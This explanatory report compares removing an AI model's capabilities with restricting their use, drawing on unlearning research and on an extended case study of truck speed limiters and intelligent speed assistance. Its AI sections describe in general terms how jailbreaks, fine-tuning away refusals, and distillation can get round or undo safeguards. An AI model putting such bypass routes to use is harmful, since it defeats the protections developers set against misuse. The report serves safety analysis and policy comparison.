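# Removing capabilities versus restricting behaviour as a safety strategy for AI

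## What it means to remove a capability and what it means to restrict its use

Capability removal and behavioural restriction are two ways of making a powerful machine safer. A speed limit sign restricts behaviour, since cars can still go faster and the limit works only as far as drivers obey it or fear a fine. A speed limiter is a device or engine setting that removes the car's ability to go above a set speed, even if the driver presses the pedal to the floor.

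When an artificial intelligence (AI) model has an ability that could do serious harm, its developer can try to remove the ability, or can leave it in place and control its use. Many methods fall somewhere between these two approaches. General-purpose AI systems can write malicious code and give expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

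### Capability, disposition and affordance

A capability is something a system can do if someone tries in earnest to get it to do it, whether or not it normally does. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a more exact definition, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. By "the model" they mean only the mathematical function at the core of a product, so content filters and other surrounding software count as background conditions. A filter therefore doesn't change the model's capabilities, though it may well change what a person can do with the model, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a separate matter.

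A disposition is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. An affordance, as the term is used here, is an action that the system's surroundings make possible for it, such as searching the internet or running a program. *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (Davis, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for the ways a technology's features shape its uses without determining them.

A developer who wants to keep an AI model from helping anyone make a flu virus spread more easily can limit the model's capabilities, dispositions or affordances. Leaving papers on the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns the techniques, limits a capability. Training the model to decline such requests limits a disposition, but the model keeps the knowledge. Withholding a tool limits an affordance. For example, an AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools to carry out tasks, might be able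 to design a DNA sequence but have no way to order it from a company that manufactures DNA.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the industry's own classification, divides mitigations in much the same way. It has separate headings for limiting capabilities, shaping behaviour and controlling access, which includes sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). Another heading covers software that detects and blocks dangerous use. This software changes how the whole product behaves without changing the model inside it.

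### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet, and can filter out material they do not want the model to learn from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

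Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't train it to behave in any particular way. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They give it examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, or reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training of this kind changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities.

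Last, developers build the model into a product. The model GPT-5, for example, is part of ChatGPT, a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Those components often include classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that sort requests or answers into allowed and blocked. Someone who uses the product over the internet cannot separate the model from the other components.

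Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. They can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the refusals away, sometimes with only dozens of examples of harmful questions and answers. The developer cannot recall the model and has little chance of tracing what became of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore emphasises choices about training data and safety training, which nobody can revise after release. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a company restricts with classifiers today may be available without them within about a year, unless the makers of open models remove it.

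### Removal and suppression

Suppression means hiding a capability from ordinary tests while leaving the means to produce it in the system. It can look just like removal from outside. A model that fails a virology exam may lack the knowledge, or may have it and not show it.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, sort common methods by whether they remove a capability or only suppress it. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs, or steering its internal activity while it runs, can only suppress a capability, since neither changes its weights. Refusal training and training on human preferences change the weights but still mostly suppress, and researchers have drawn the hidden capabilities out again with stronger methods. Data filtering and unlearning (altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge)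 aim at removal, though several studies have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that later re-emerged. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that a capability is absent, and not just hidden, as an open problem.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only through explicit training. This test is helpful, but it doesn't account for how much training is needed. It counts a capability as absent even if ten minutes of fine-tuning would bring it back, though such a capability has hardly been removed.

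In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that deleting something from a model is very different from deleting it from a database. A model's weights contain no separate entry for a given fact, so the dependable way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for a large model.

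Retraining a model without certain data also doesn't guarantee that it loses the related capability. If a phone number is taken out of the training data, the retrained model may still produce it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained on a dataset with no in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still generate the character because some personal photographs in the dataset include him. The dangerous skills that worry AI developers are similarly hard to remove. A model can learn "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", an example from Bogen and colleagues, from many sources, and there is no obvious boundary around the material that teaches it.

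Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for these strategies. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for training data and "suppression" for outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues use "capability control" for every measure from data filtering to the classifiers on a finished product. This wide term suits their purpose of separating hard limits from alignment, the broader effort to make models follow human intentions and values. It is too wide for comparing strategies because it covers both removing a capability and restricting its use. In this report, capability removal means changing a system so that it can no longer do something, even when someone tries to make it. Behavioural restriction means using a rule, training or a filter to stop a system from using a capability it still has. Withholding a tool leaves the model's own capabilities intact, though it can make an action impossible for the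 system as a whole.

### The arguments for each strategy

The argument for removal starts with misuse, since nobody can extract from a model a capability it does not have. A restriction has to hold against every wording an attacker might try, and attackers have found many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model or its classifiers to allow what they should block. The *Singapore Consensus* records that one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. Developers have since made jailbreaks much more laborious but have not eliminated them. A removed capability is also absent from every copy of the weights, so removal still gives some protection, without other safeguards, after the weights are published or stolen.

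A broader version of this argument concerns harms nobody has foreseen. Developers can train a model to refuse only the kinds of misuse they have thought of. If a model for high-stakes work has only the knowledge and abilities its task requires, many failures become impossible without anyone having to list them in advance. Researchers call such a model safely scoped. It can still be broad, since many tasks require broad knowledge, but an image generator can be useful without being able to make deepfake pornography of real people. AlphaFold is an extreme case, because it is very good at predicting the shapes of proteins and has neither the breadth nor the independence to cause harm elsewhere. The argument is strongest when developers choose what to put into a model, because deleting a list of known dangers from a general model still depends on someone having foreseen them.

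The argument for restricting a capability rather than removing it rests partly on the fact that the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Making vaccines requires virology, and defending computer networks requires understanding attacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such content would severely degrade a model's usefulness across science, medicine and security. Restrictions can also vary by user, whereas a capability removed from a model's weights is unavailable to everyone who uses that model. A developer might give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely and keep the stricter version for the public.

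Restrictions also address some cases that removal misses. A model may reconstruct deleted knowledge by combining facts that everyone regards as harmless, or a user may paste the missing document into the conversation. A classifier that reads the answer may catch the knowledge in either case, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues recommend controls at this level. But the classifier itself needs the forbidden knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that developers will probably have to train a filter on Spiderman to block pictures of him. The product as a whole may therefore still contain knowledge that was removed from its main model.

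The main advantage of restrictions is that they can depend on context, but this also makes them vulnerable, because attackers routinely disguise harmful requests as educational ones. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that some help, such as detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, should be off limits in every context. That seems right when the only evidence of a good purpose is what the user has typed. It is less convincing when a company has checked who the user is, and in that case there is a good argument for restricting the capability rather than removing it. Such checks cannot protect a model that anyone can download.

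### Ranking and comparing the measures

Workplace safety has a long-standing order of preference for protective measures, called the hierarchy of controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016) puts eliminating a hazard first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls (such as barriers and ventilation), administrative controls (rules and procedures for people), and protective equipment. The higher measures are more effective because they work without much human involvement. A speed limit sign is an administrative control, while a speed limiter is an engineering control because it restricts the car's speed but leaves the engine's power intact. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls*, one mark of a good engineering control is that users cannot modify or interfere with it.

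An archived edition of the *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that elimination may be inexpensive while a process is being designed but tends to be the hardest measure to introduce into an existing one. This closely parallels the difference in AI between leaving a subject out of the pretraining data and trying to remove it from the model afterwards.

The analogy has limits. A factory can often switch to a less toxic solvent and go on making the same product, whereas a vaccine developer has no substitute for virology. Factory workers, moreover, are not usually trying to get at the hazard. The hierarchy gives a reason to look at removal first, but whether removal is worth it depends on the case, and four questions help to decide:

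- What exactly does the measure limit: a capability, a disposition or an affordance?
- How well does it work, in tests that resemble the use people are worried about? Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who can spot forged vases from one Chinese dynasty. His success is evidence about another dynasty only if the vases are similar enough.
- What would it cost to bring the ability back, or to get round the restriction?
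- What useful work do people lose?

The money, computing, data and skill needed to restore an ability deserve the most attention because removal is hardly ever absolute. Anyone with enough chips and text can train a new model that has the missing ability. A reasonable benchmark is therefore a model that never had the ability. Removal has gone as far as it can when restoring the ability takes as many resources as teaching it to that model.

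Existing methods differ widely in how much training it takes to undo them. A few dozen training examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that unlearning methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). It also cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after pretraining did. An attacker may still be able to do ten times as much training if the original amount was small, so the ratio alone does not settle whether such a model is safe to publish.

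Computing is not always the main expense in restoring a removed ability. Someone who already has the right document can supply it in a prompt for almost nothing. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A removed ability therefore probably becomes cheaper to restore once another accessible model has it.

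How hard it must be to restore a removed capability depends on who would try to restore it. Siddiqui and colleagues grant that an adversary with unlimited resources and full access could defeat removal, but argue that making restoration harder is still worthwhile because most realistic adversaries have limited means. Their argument is stronger for a model that stays on a company's servers, where attackers often have to repeat one another's work. With an open-weight model, one capable group can restore the ability and publish the altered weights for everyone else to download.

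## Speed limiters on heavy trucks

A heavy truck's speed limiter is a setting in the computer that controls the engine, usually between 56 and 70 mph (90 and 113 km/h). Australia, the European Union, Japan and the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Quebec require limiters on heavy trucks. The United States does not, but most large trucking companies there use them to save fuel and reduce crashes.

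### How the limiter works and who controls it

*Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes how speed limiters work. A sensor counts the turns of the shaft that carries power from the gearbox towards the wheels. The engine computer converts this count into road speed, using stored figures for tyre size and rear-axle gear ratio. Once the truck reaches the set speed, the computer restricts the fuel. Nearly all heavy diesel trucks built in North America since the 1995 model year have this function, so switching it on costs a company little or nothing. Older trucks had mechanical governors, which drivers could bypass fairly easily.

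A speed limiter leaves the engine at full power, so the truck can still haul a full load up a hill and could cruise at 75 mph if somebody raised the setting. Even without tampering, the truck can exceed its setting on a descent, because gravity speeds it up after the computer has cut the fuel. An official in the Australian state of Victoria said a fully loaded truck could exceed the setting by more than 15 km/h (9 mph).

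A password makes the limit hard to bypass. The truck's owner holds it and can change the maximum speed by connecting a computer with the right software. Hanowski and colleagues put the cost of the software and equipment at $500 to $1,000, and an owner without them can pay a dealer to make the change. Some manufacturers also sell options that loosen the limit, such as a temporary override or a higher top speed for drivers who save fuel.

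Whether a speed limiter removes a capability or only restricts its use depends on whose capability it is. A driver who works for a trucking company and doesn't have the password to change the limiter's setting has lost the ability to drive at 75 mph on level ground. The company still has that ability, since it can raise the setting whenever it likes. A self-employed driver who owns the truck both drives it and has the password, so for them the limiter is little more than a rule. People who use an AI model through a company's website and people who have downloaded its weights differ in a similar way.

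Lawmakers could require manufacturers to lock the speed setting so that owners can't change it. Manufacturers already lock some other settings, including the engine's maximum revolutions. The US Truck Manufacturers Association estimated that developing tamper-resistant limiters would cost the industry $35 million to $50 million, and tamper-proof ones $150 million to $200 million, according to a 2011 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A complete lock would also cause problems for owners who fit different tyres or a different axle, because the computer will calculate the wrong speed unless they give it new figures.

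### Tampering and enforcement

Someone can defeat the limiter by storing a false tyre size or gear ratio, so that the computer calculates a speed lower than the real one while the displayed limit stays legal. Others misuse the reward options or buy devices that reprogram the engine.

Ontario requires heavy trucks to have speed limiters set to no more than 105 km/h (65 mph). *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018), the provincial transport ministry's own study, describes how officers check the setting. They plug a reader into the truck, but it displays only some of the relevant settings. The law therefore adds a test that does not depend on the truck's computer, which is that officers may assume a truck has no working limiter if it is travelling at 115 km/h (71 mph) or more. The extra 10 km/h allows for hills. Fines range from 250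 to 20,000 Canadian dollars, and the most common fine is 390 dollars.

Between August 2014 and August 2015, officers stopped 496 Ontario and Quebec trucks for speeding on 100 km/h highways and tried to read their speed limiter settings. In 239 trucks (48 per cent), the reader showed exactly 105 km/h, although the truck had been going faster. Another 138 gave no reading, which may also be a sign of tampering. Plonka and colleagues treat all 239 as deliberate evasion. This probably overcounts, because the most common speed in this group was 110 km/h, which a properly limited truck can reach on a descent.

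Trucks stopped for speeding are not typical. In a survey of 1,139 trucks on Ontario's major highways the following winter, about 80 per cent were travelling at or below 105 km/h, and 105 was the most common speed. Officers also measured 47 large buses, which do not need limiters in Ontario, and 92 per cent were going faster than 105. Neither sample was random and the bus sample was small, but the wide gap suggests that limiters hold back many truck drivers. Australia's National Transport Commission estimated in 2006 that people had tampered with 10 to 30 per cent of limiters.

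### Energy and time at 65 and 75 mph

The case for a lower top speed rests partly on the fact that a truck's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. An 80,000 lb truck (about 36,300 kg) has roughly 20.4 million joules at 75 mph and 15.3 million at 65 mph, so cutting its speed by 13 per cent cuts its energy by 25 per cent. The brakes have to absorb the truck's kinetic energy to stop it, so with the same braking force the braking distance also falls by a quarter.

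If the truck can't stop in time and hits a car, the people in the car suffer most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, told US regulators that 97 per cent of the people killed in collisions between heavy trucks and passenger vehicles were in the passenger vehicles.

Lowering a truck's steady speed from 75 mph to 65 mph adds about an hour to a 500-mile trip, which takes 7 hours 42 minutes instead of 6 hours 40 minutes. In ten hours of driving, the truck covers 650 miles instead of 750.

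Companies and drivers do not share this loss equally. A Canadian government study, summarised by Hanowski and colleagues, estimated that running at 65 mph instead of 75 mph lowers a carrier's overall costs by 9.5 per cent, because the fuel saved is worth more than the time lost. But drivers are often paid by the mile, as they were at every company in Hanowski and colleagues' study, and a driver held to 65 mph instead of 75 mph earns about 13 per cent less for each hour on the open road. In 2007, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) surveyed its members who drove for companies, and more than 80 per cent said they would rather work for one that did not require a limiter.

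### Rules in Europe and Canada

Australia began requiring limiters on new heavy vehicles in 1990. The EU followed in 1992 with Directive 92/6/EEC, which capped trucks over 12 tonnes at 90 km/h (56 mph) and buses over 10 tonnes at 100 km/h (62 mph). Directive 2002/85/EC extended the requirement to trucks over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses. The United Kingdom also required tamper-proof devices on new vehicles and barred trucks and buses with limiters from the outside lanes of its motorways.

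Neither the EU nor Australia carried out empirical studies before legislating. In 2008, Canadian officials examined the experience of Australia, Sweden and the UK and still found no study there that directly linked limiters to safer roads.

Ontario and Quebec introduced their 105 km/h requirement together on 1 January 2009. Ontario's law covers most trucks over about 11.8 tonnes built since 1995. According to Transport Canada, the federal transport department, its main supporters were two industry groups, the Canadian Trucking Alliance and the Ontario Trucking Association. Gene Michaud, a truck driver whose limiter was set at 109.4 km/h, challenged the law with OOIDA's backing. He argued that the law made driving more dangerous and so violated the right to security of the person in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A justice of the peace agreed in 2012, but a higher court reversed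 the decision the next year after hearing new evidence, including a paper from the US fleet study by Hanowski and colleagues. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2016.

### The US proposal and its withdrawal

In the United States, too, large trucking companies asked for a mandate. In September 2006 the safety group Road Safe America and nine carriers petitioned the government to require limiters set at no more than 68 mph. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade body, filed a similar petition in October and asked for tamper-resistant limiters. OOIDA opposed the mandate and accused the big companies, which had already limited their own trucks, of trying to slow down the independent operators who compete with them for drivers. The accusation is plausible, given how drivers feel about limiters, but it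 doesn't show that the companies were wrong about safety.

Two federal agencies took up the petitions: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for new vehicles, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced their joint proposal ten years after the petitions, in *U.S. DOT Proposes Speed Limiters for Large Commercial Vehicles* (2016). The proposal covered new vehicles over 26,000 lb and invited comments on caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph. It would have let inspectors read a truck's current speed setting and the two before it, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA revs up plan to mandate speed limits on truck engines*. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported the ATA's complaint that the agencies had left out its request for tamper-proofing.

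The agencies estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, a benefit they valued at $716 million to $2.4 billion. They expected lower fuel use and emissions to save another $848 million. They put the annual cost of the rule at $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the speed. They estimated that a 68 mph cap would save 27 to 96 lives a year and a 60 mph cap 162 to 498, though they had less confidence in the figures for 60 mph. All these estimates assume that crashes would become less severe. The agencies did not estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause.

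In May 2022 FMCSA announced a revised plan in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operations; Speed Limiting Devices*. The plan would have made trucking companies, instead of manufacturers, responsible for limiting trucks' speed, and it would have applied to trucks already on the road if their engine computers could limit speed. IIHS (2022) urged the agency to finish the rule without further delay. More than 15,000 of the 15,638 comments FMCSA received opposed the plan.

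The agencies withdrew both plans on 24 July 2025 and gave their reasons in FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). Many of the reasons concerned missing evidence:

- They could not say whether the rule would cause more crashes than it prevented, particularly crashes in which cars run into the back of slower trucks.
- Automatic emergency braking, which a growing share of trucks have, might prevent some of the crashes that they had expected limiters to make less severe.
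- They doubted that results from other countries would hold on American roads.
- They had no reliable figures for delays to other drivers, for losses on urgent deliveries such as farm goods, or for the extra trucks that companies might need if each one covered less ground in a day.

The agencies also had legal and political reasons. More than half the states post limits above the proposed caps on rural interstates, so a federal cap would have undercut the states' authority to set speed limits. The agencies accepted that the rule might conflict with Congress's 1995 repeal of the national speed limit, and added that it could reduce the profits of small owner-operators.

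The point about emergency braking is weaker than the others. A truck with automatic brakes still stops in a shorter distance from 65 mph than from 75 mph, so the two measures can work together, and the ATA had suggested a 70 mph cap for trucks with both automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. The agencies had a stronger point about the lack of crash data, but there was more evidence than their notice suggests. They did not mention Hanowski and colleagues' study, which FMCSA itself had sponsored, or Ontario's evaluation.

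### Evidence from crash records

Hanowski and colleagues collected crash records for 2007 to 2009 from 20 US trucking companies, 14 with active limiters and 6 without. The records covered 15,866 crashes over about 138,000 truck-years (one truck-year is one truck in service for one year). Reviewers who did not know which companies used limiters identified the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. They counted only crashes on highways with a posted limit of 60 mph or more, and excluded those caused by things such as ice, a burst tyre or a sleeping driver. About 15 per cent of the crashes qualified.

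Companies without limiters had 5.0 relevant crashes per 100 truck-years, and companies with limiters had 1.4. A statistical model that allowed for variation between companies gave a smaller ratio of 1.94, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.07 to 3.49. One company had 486 of the 636 relevant crashes in the group without limiters. Without that company, the group's rate falls to about 2.3 per 100 truck-years, or 1.6 times the rate of the companies with limiters.

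Selection is a bigger problem, because the companies decided for themselves whether to use limiters. Those that used them had drivers with better records of inspections and traffic violations. Their average federal driver safety score was 27, compared with 49 for the other companies (lower is better). Hanowski and colleagues reply that a general commitment to safety would have reduced crashes of every kind, but the two groups' overall crash rates did not differ significantly.

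This reply is not very convincing. Some companies recorded every scraped mirror and others only serious crashes, so the overall rates are hard to compare. All six companies without limiters also had average trips of 500 miles or more, compared with six of the 14 with limiters. Trucks on long trips spend more of their time on fast highways, the only roads where a crash could count as relevant. The researchers had no mileage figures to correct for this, and trip length was too closely tied to limiter use for their model to separate the two. They also found no relationship between the speed a company set on its limiters and its rate of relevant crashes.

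A mandate avoids the selection problem because every company has to comply. Plonka and colleagues compared police-reported collisions in Ontario from 2006 to 2008 with those from 2010 to 2012. Among truck drivers at fault in collisions on 100 km/h highways, the number whose fault was speeding fell from 46 of 4,320 (1.1 per cent) to 11 of 3,817 (0.3 per cent). The share also fell among drivers of other vehicles, from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent. After allowing for that decline, the researchers found a further fall of 61 per cent among truck drivers.

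The comparison with other vehicles is meant to account for other changes in those years, such as in the weather or the economy. Plonka and colleagues acknowledge that cars are a poor match for trucks. They would have preferred to use buses and lighter commercial vehicles, but these had too few collisions.

Their results for 80 km/h roads raise another doubt. The share of at-fault truck drivers who had been speeding on these roads fell from 1.37 to 0.56 per cent, while the share for other drivers fell only from 2.73 to 2.37 per cent. Plonka and colleagues take this as evidence that truck drivers did not speed on slower roads to make up for lost time. But a truck capped at 105 km/h can still exceed an 80 km/h limit by 25 km/h. The limiters may have prevented the most extreme speeding on these roads, but a fall this large suggests that something else also made truck drivers slow down. If so,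 the limiters caused only part of the improvement on the faster highways.

The Ontario figures also show how few collisions a limiter can address. Even before the mandate, police recorded only about 1 per cent of at-fault truck drivers on the fast highways as speeding. They record driving too fast for the conditions separately, and a limiter set at 65 mph does not stop a truck from doing 50 mph on ice. In a large US government study of truck crashes, 23 per cent involved a truck travelling too fast for the conditions, almost always below the posted limit. Limiters may still save a worthwhile number of lives, because crashes at the highest speeds are the most deadly, but Ontario had too few fatal crashes for the researchers to test this.

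The longest record comes from the UK, where the crash involvement rate for heavy trucks with speed limiters fell by 26 per cent between 1993 and 2005. British officials credited the limiters with a significant part of the fall but accepted that other changes may have contributed.

### Slower trucks among faster cars

OOIDA's main objection is that limiters cause other kinds of crashes. If cars travel at 75 mph and trucks can do only 65, cars constantly catch up with trucks. Drivers brake, change lanes and take risks to get past, and some run into the back of a truck. The truck driver cannot speed up to get out of trouble or to let a car merge. A limited truck also takes a long time to overtake another, and traffic builds up behind them. OOIDA called the 2016 proposal a "dangerous mandate". The Truckload Carriers Association raised the same concern about the 2006 petitions, though by 2022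 it supported a limiter rule.

Supporters of limiters accept that the speed difference exists. J.B. Hunt, a large carrier that signed one of the 2006 petitions, agreed that it could be a hazard but thought trucks that break the speed limit were a greater one. IIHS pointed out that trucks already travel more slowly than cars. A trucking research institute measured speeds by radar in a 75 mph zone and found that 92 per cent of trucks kept to the limit, compared with 45 per cent of cars. Another carrier, Schneider National, had limited most of its fleet to 65 mph since 1996. It reported that its trucks without limiters covered 17 per cent of the company's miles but had 40 per cent of its serious collisions. That is more than three times as many serious collisions per mile as its limited trucks had, though this raw comparison may reflect differences in drivers and routes.

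Ontario's records allow a more direct test of the objection. If it were right, other vehicles should have run into the back of trucks more often after 2009. Among trucks in collisions on 100 km/h highways, the share struck from behind hardly changed, from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, and the number fell from 951 to 882. Among other vehicles, the share rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent. The US fleet study is less useful because its reviewers did not count a car hitting a truck from behind as a relevant crash. Hanowski and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefits of limiters far outweigh the danger from speed differences, a stronger conclusion than their main result supports.

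The Ontario result is good evidence for Ontario but much weaker evidence for an American highway with a 75 mph limit. In Ontario, a truck with a limiter can still go slightly faster than the posted limit of 100 km/h, whereas a 65 mph cap on the American highway would hold trucks 10 mph below the speed limit for cars. This difference gave the US agencies good reason to hesitate over foreign results.

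The closest American evidence comes from states that post lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. Plonka and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found no consistent safety advantage in giving both the same limit. They also cite a 2009 analysis of 15 years of state data, which linked higher speed limits to more deaths but found no significant effect from the difference between the two limits. This evidence counts against the objection, but it is imperfect because a truck driver can exceed a posted limit for a few seconds to pass another vehicle, which a limiter would prevent.

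Other evidence suggests the objection is right about crowded roads. In traffic simulations for the Canadian government, a 105 km/h limiter made freely flowing traffic safer, but above about 1,250 vehicles per lane per hour it led to more conflicts between vehicles and reduced safety, especially near ramps where traffic merges. British and Swedish officials restricted where speed-limited trucks could overtake because slow overtaking was a problem. Overdrive's *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate* notes that Ontario's evaluation does not settle the matter because it did not examine most other ways cars and trucks interfere with each other.

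Bill Graves, then the ATA's president, welcomed the 2012 fleet study as proof of the need to "slow all vehicles down, including large trucks", according to Overdrive's *FMCSA study*. Slowing cars as well would remove much of the speed difference between cars and trucks, and one trucking company told NHTSA that cars should have limiters too. But a limiter with a single top speed prevents speeding only on the fastest roads. In OOIDA's survey, more than 80 per cent of drivers admitted to speeding where the posted limit was lower than their limiter's setting. A limiter could prevent this only if it followed the posted limit.

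## Speed limiters that follow the posted limit

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the local speed limit and warns the driver or holds the vehicle to it. Unlike a truck's fixed limiter, ISA can act on any road whose limit it can identify. The European Union has required ISA in every new car since July 2024, but drivers can switch it off. Eight US states and the District of Columbia have passed laws to put a stricter version in the cars of people who speed dangerously or repeatedly.

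### How ISA finds the limit and acts on it

An ISA system finds the speed limit with a map, a camera or both. With a map, a satellite receiver works out which road the car is on, and the system looks up that road's limit in a database. With a camera, software reads the signs as the car passes them.

Systems differ most in what happens when the car reaches the limit:

- A warning is a sound, a light or a vibration, and the driver can ignore it.
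- Pedal resistance makes the accelerator harder to press, but the driver can push through it.
- A cap with an override stops the car from accelerating past the limit unless the driver presses a button or pushes the pedal down hard.
- A cap without an override holds until somebody else, such as a fleet manager, lifts it.

The capping devices now on sale stop the accelerator from working but do not brake, so a car that enters a slower zone coasts down to the new limit (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024, *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, a study by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center).

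A warning can only make a driver less inclined to speed, while a cap removes the capability to speed except when the driver briefly overrides it. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2022), a review of driver assistance technology, rates the safety benefit of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) as uncertain when the system warns, positive when it assists and strongly positive when it restricts.

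### The European rule and its off switch

The EU's Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires every system to show the driver the limit when the car exceeds it, and to include either a warning or speed control. Manufacturers can therefore comply by using an audible warning instead of speed control.

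Drivers must be able to switch the system off, fully or in part, but it comes back on each time they start the car. Even systems that cut engine power at the limit let the driver override them by pressing the accelerator further, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that had wanted a stronger rule.

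In tests that ETSC commissioned, drivers found audible warnings irritating, and ETSC predicted that many would turn them off. FERSI (2022), an association of European road safety institutes, published this criticism and a complaint that carmakers had lobbied for permission to fit the cheapest possible system.

The regulation provides a way to check the prediction by requiring carmakers to report how much of the time, or of the distance, people drive with each function switched on. Approval authorities must send the combined figures to the Commission every six months for two years, starting in July 2024. The published evidence comes mainly from surveys. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, 46 per cent of drivers said they turned off speed assist at least some of the time, which made it the feature they turned off most.

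Truck drivers seem to mind ISA less. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (ETSC, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of the more than 500 truck drivers surveyed by the German Road Safety Council did not use their assistance systems continuously. But trans.info reported that only 16 per cent said they did not use ISA regularly, compared with 56 per cent for lane keeping. Truck drivers already have a fixed limiter and often an employer who checks on them, so they may have less reason to switch ISA off.

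Neither survey measures how much drivers speed with the system off. The 46 per cent includes both drivers who silenced it once on a holiday and drivers who silence it every morning. But an EU driver who wants to speed can clearly do so with almost no effort.

### Why fines and suspended licences fail with some drivers

Fines and licence suspensions are behavioural restrictions that work on most drivers, but some keep speeding. A police officer on Staten Island had collected 547 speed-camera and red-light violations since 2022, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026).

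A speed-camera ticket in New York City costs $50, so sixteen in a year cost $800, which a well-paid driver can treat as the price of driving fast. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) makes this point and adds that raising fines mainly hurts poorer drivers, who may lose their licences over the debt without becoming safer.

Suspending a licence takes away the legal right to drive but leaves the driver with the car and keys. About 75 per cent of people with suspended licences keep driving, according to a model law that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators published in January 2026. The model law cites the National Cooperative Highway Research Program for the figure, and it appears in the Hawaii Department of Transportation's *SB2429 Relating to Traffic Safety* (2026), a collection of testimony to the state senate.

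The figure covers people who lost their licences for any reason, including unpaid debts, so it may not be accurate for dangerous speeders. It also doesn't show how much they drive or how fast. It does show that suspension often fails to keep people off the road. When suspension does work, drivers can lose their jobs. This gave legislators a second reason to look for an alternative such as the speed limiter, which still lets people drive to work.

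### The US laws for repeat speeders

Families for Safe Streets' *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) counts six states that passed such laws in 2026: Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. The group, which represents crash survivors and bereaved families, campaigned for them. The District of Columbia, Virginia and Washington State had acted earlier. The laws differ in whom they cover and in how much they leave to a judge:

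- The District of Columbia passed the first law in February 2024. Yahoodik and colleagues describe it as requiring a cap in the vehicles of drivers with convictions for speeding or reckless driving.
- Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026. It covers people with a conviction for driving over 100 mph, and judges decide whether to order a device, according to Land Line's *Lawmakers bet on tech to put the brakes on dangerous driving* (2025). They can do so instead of suspending the licence.
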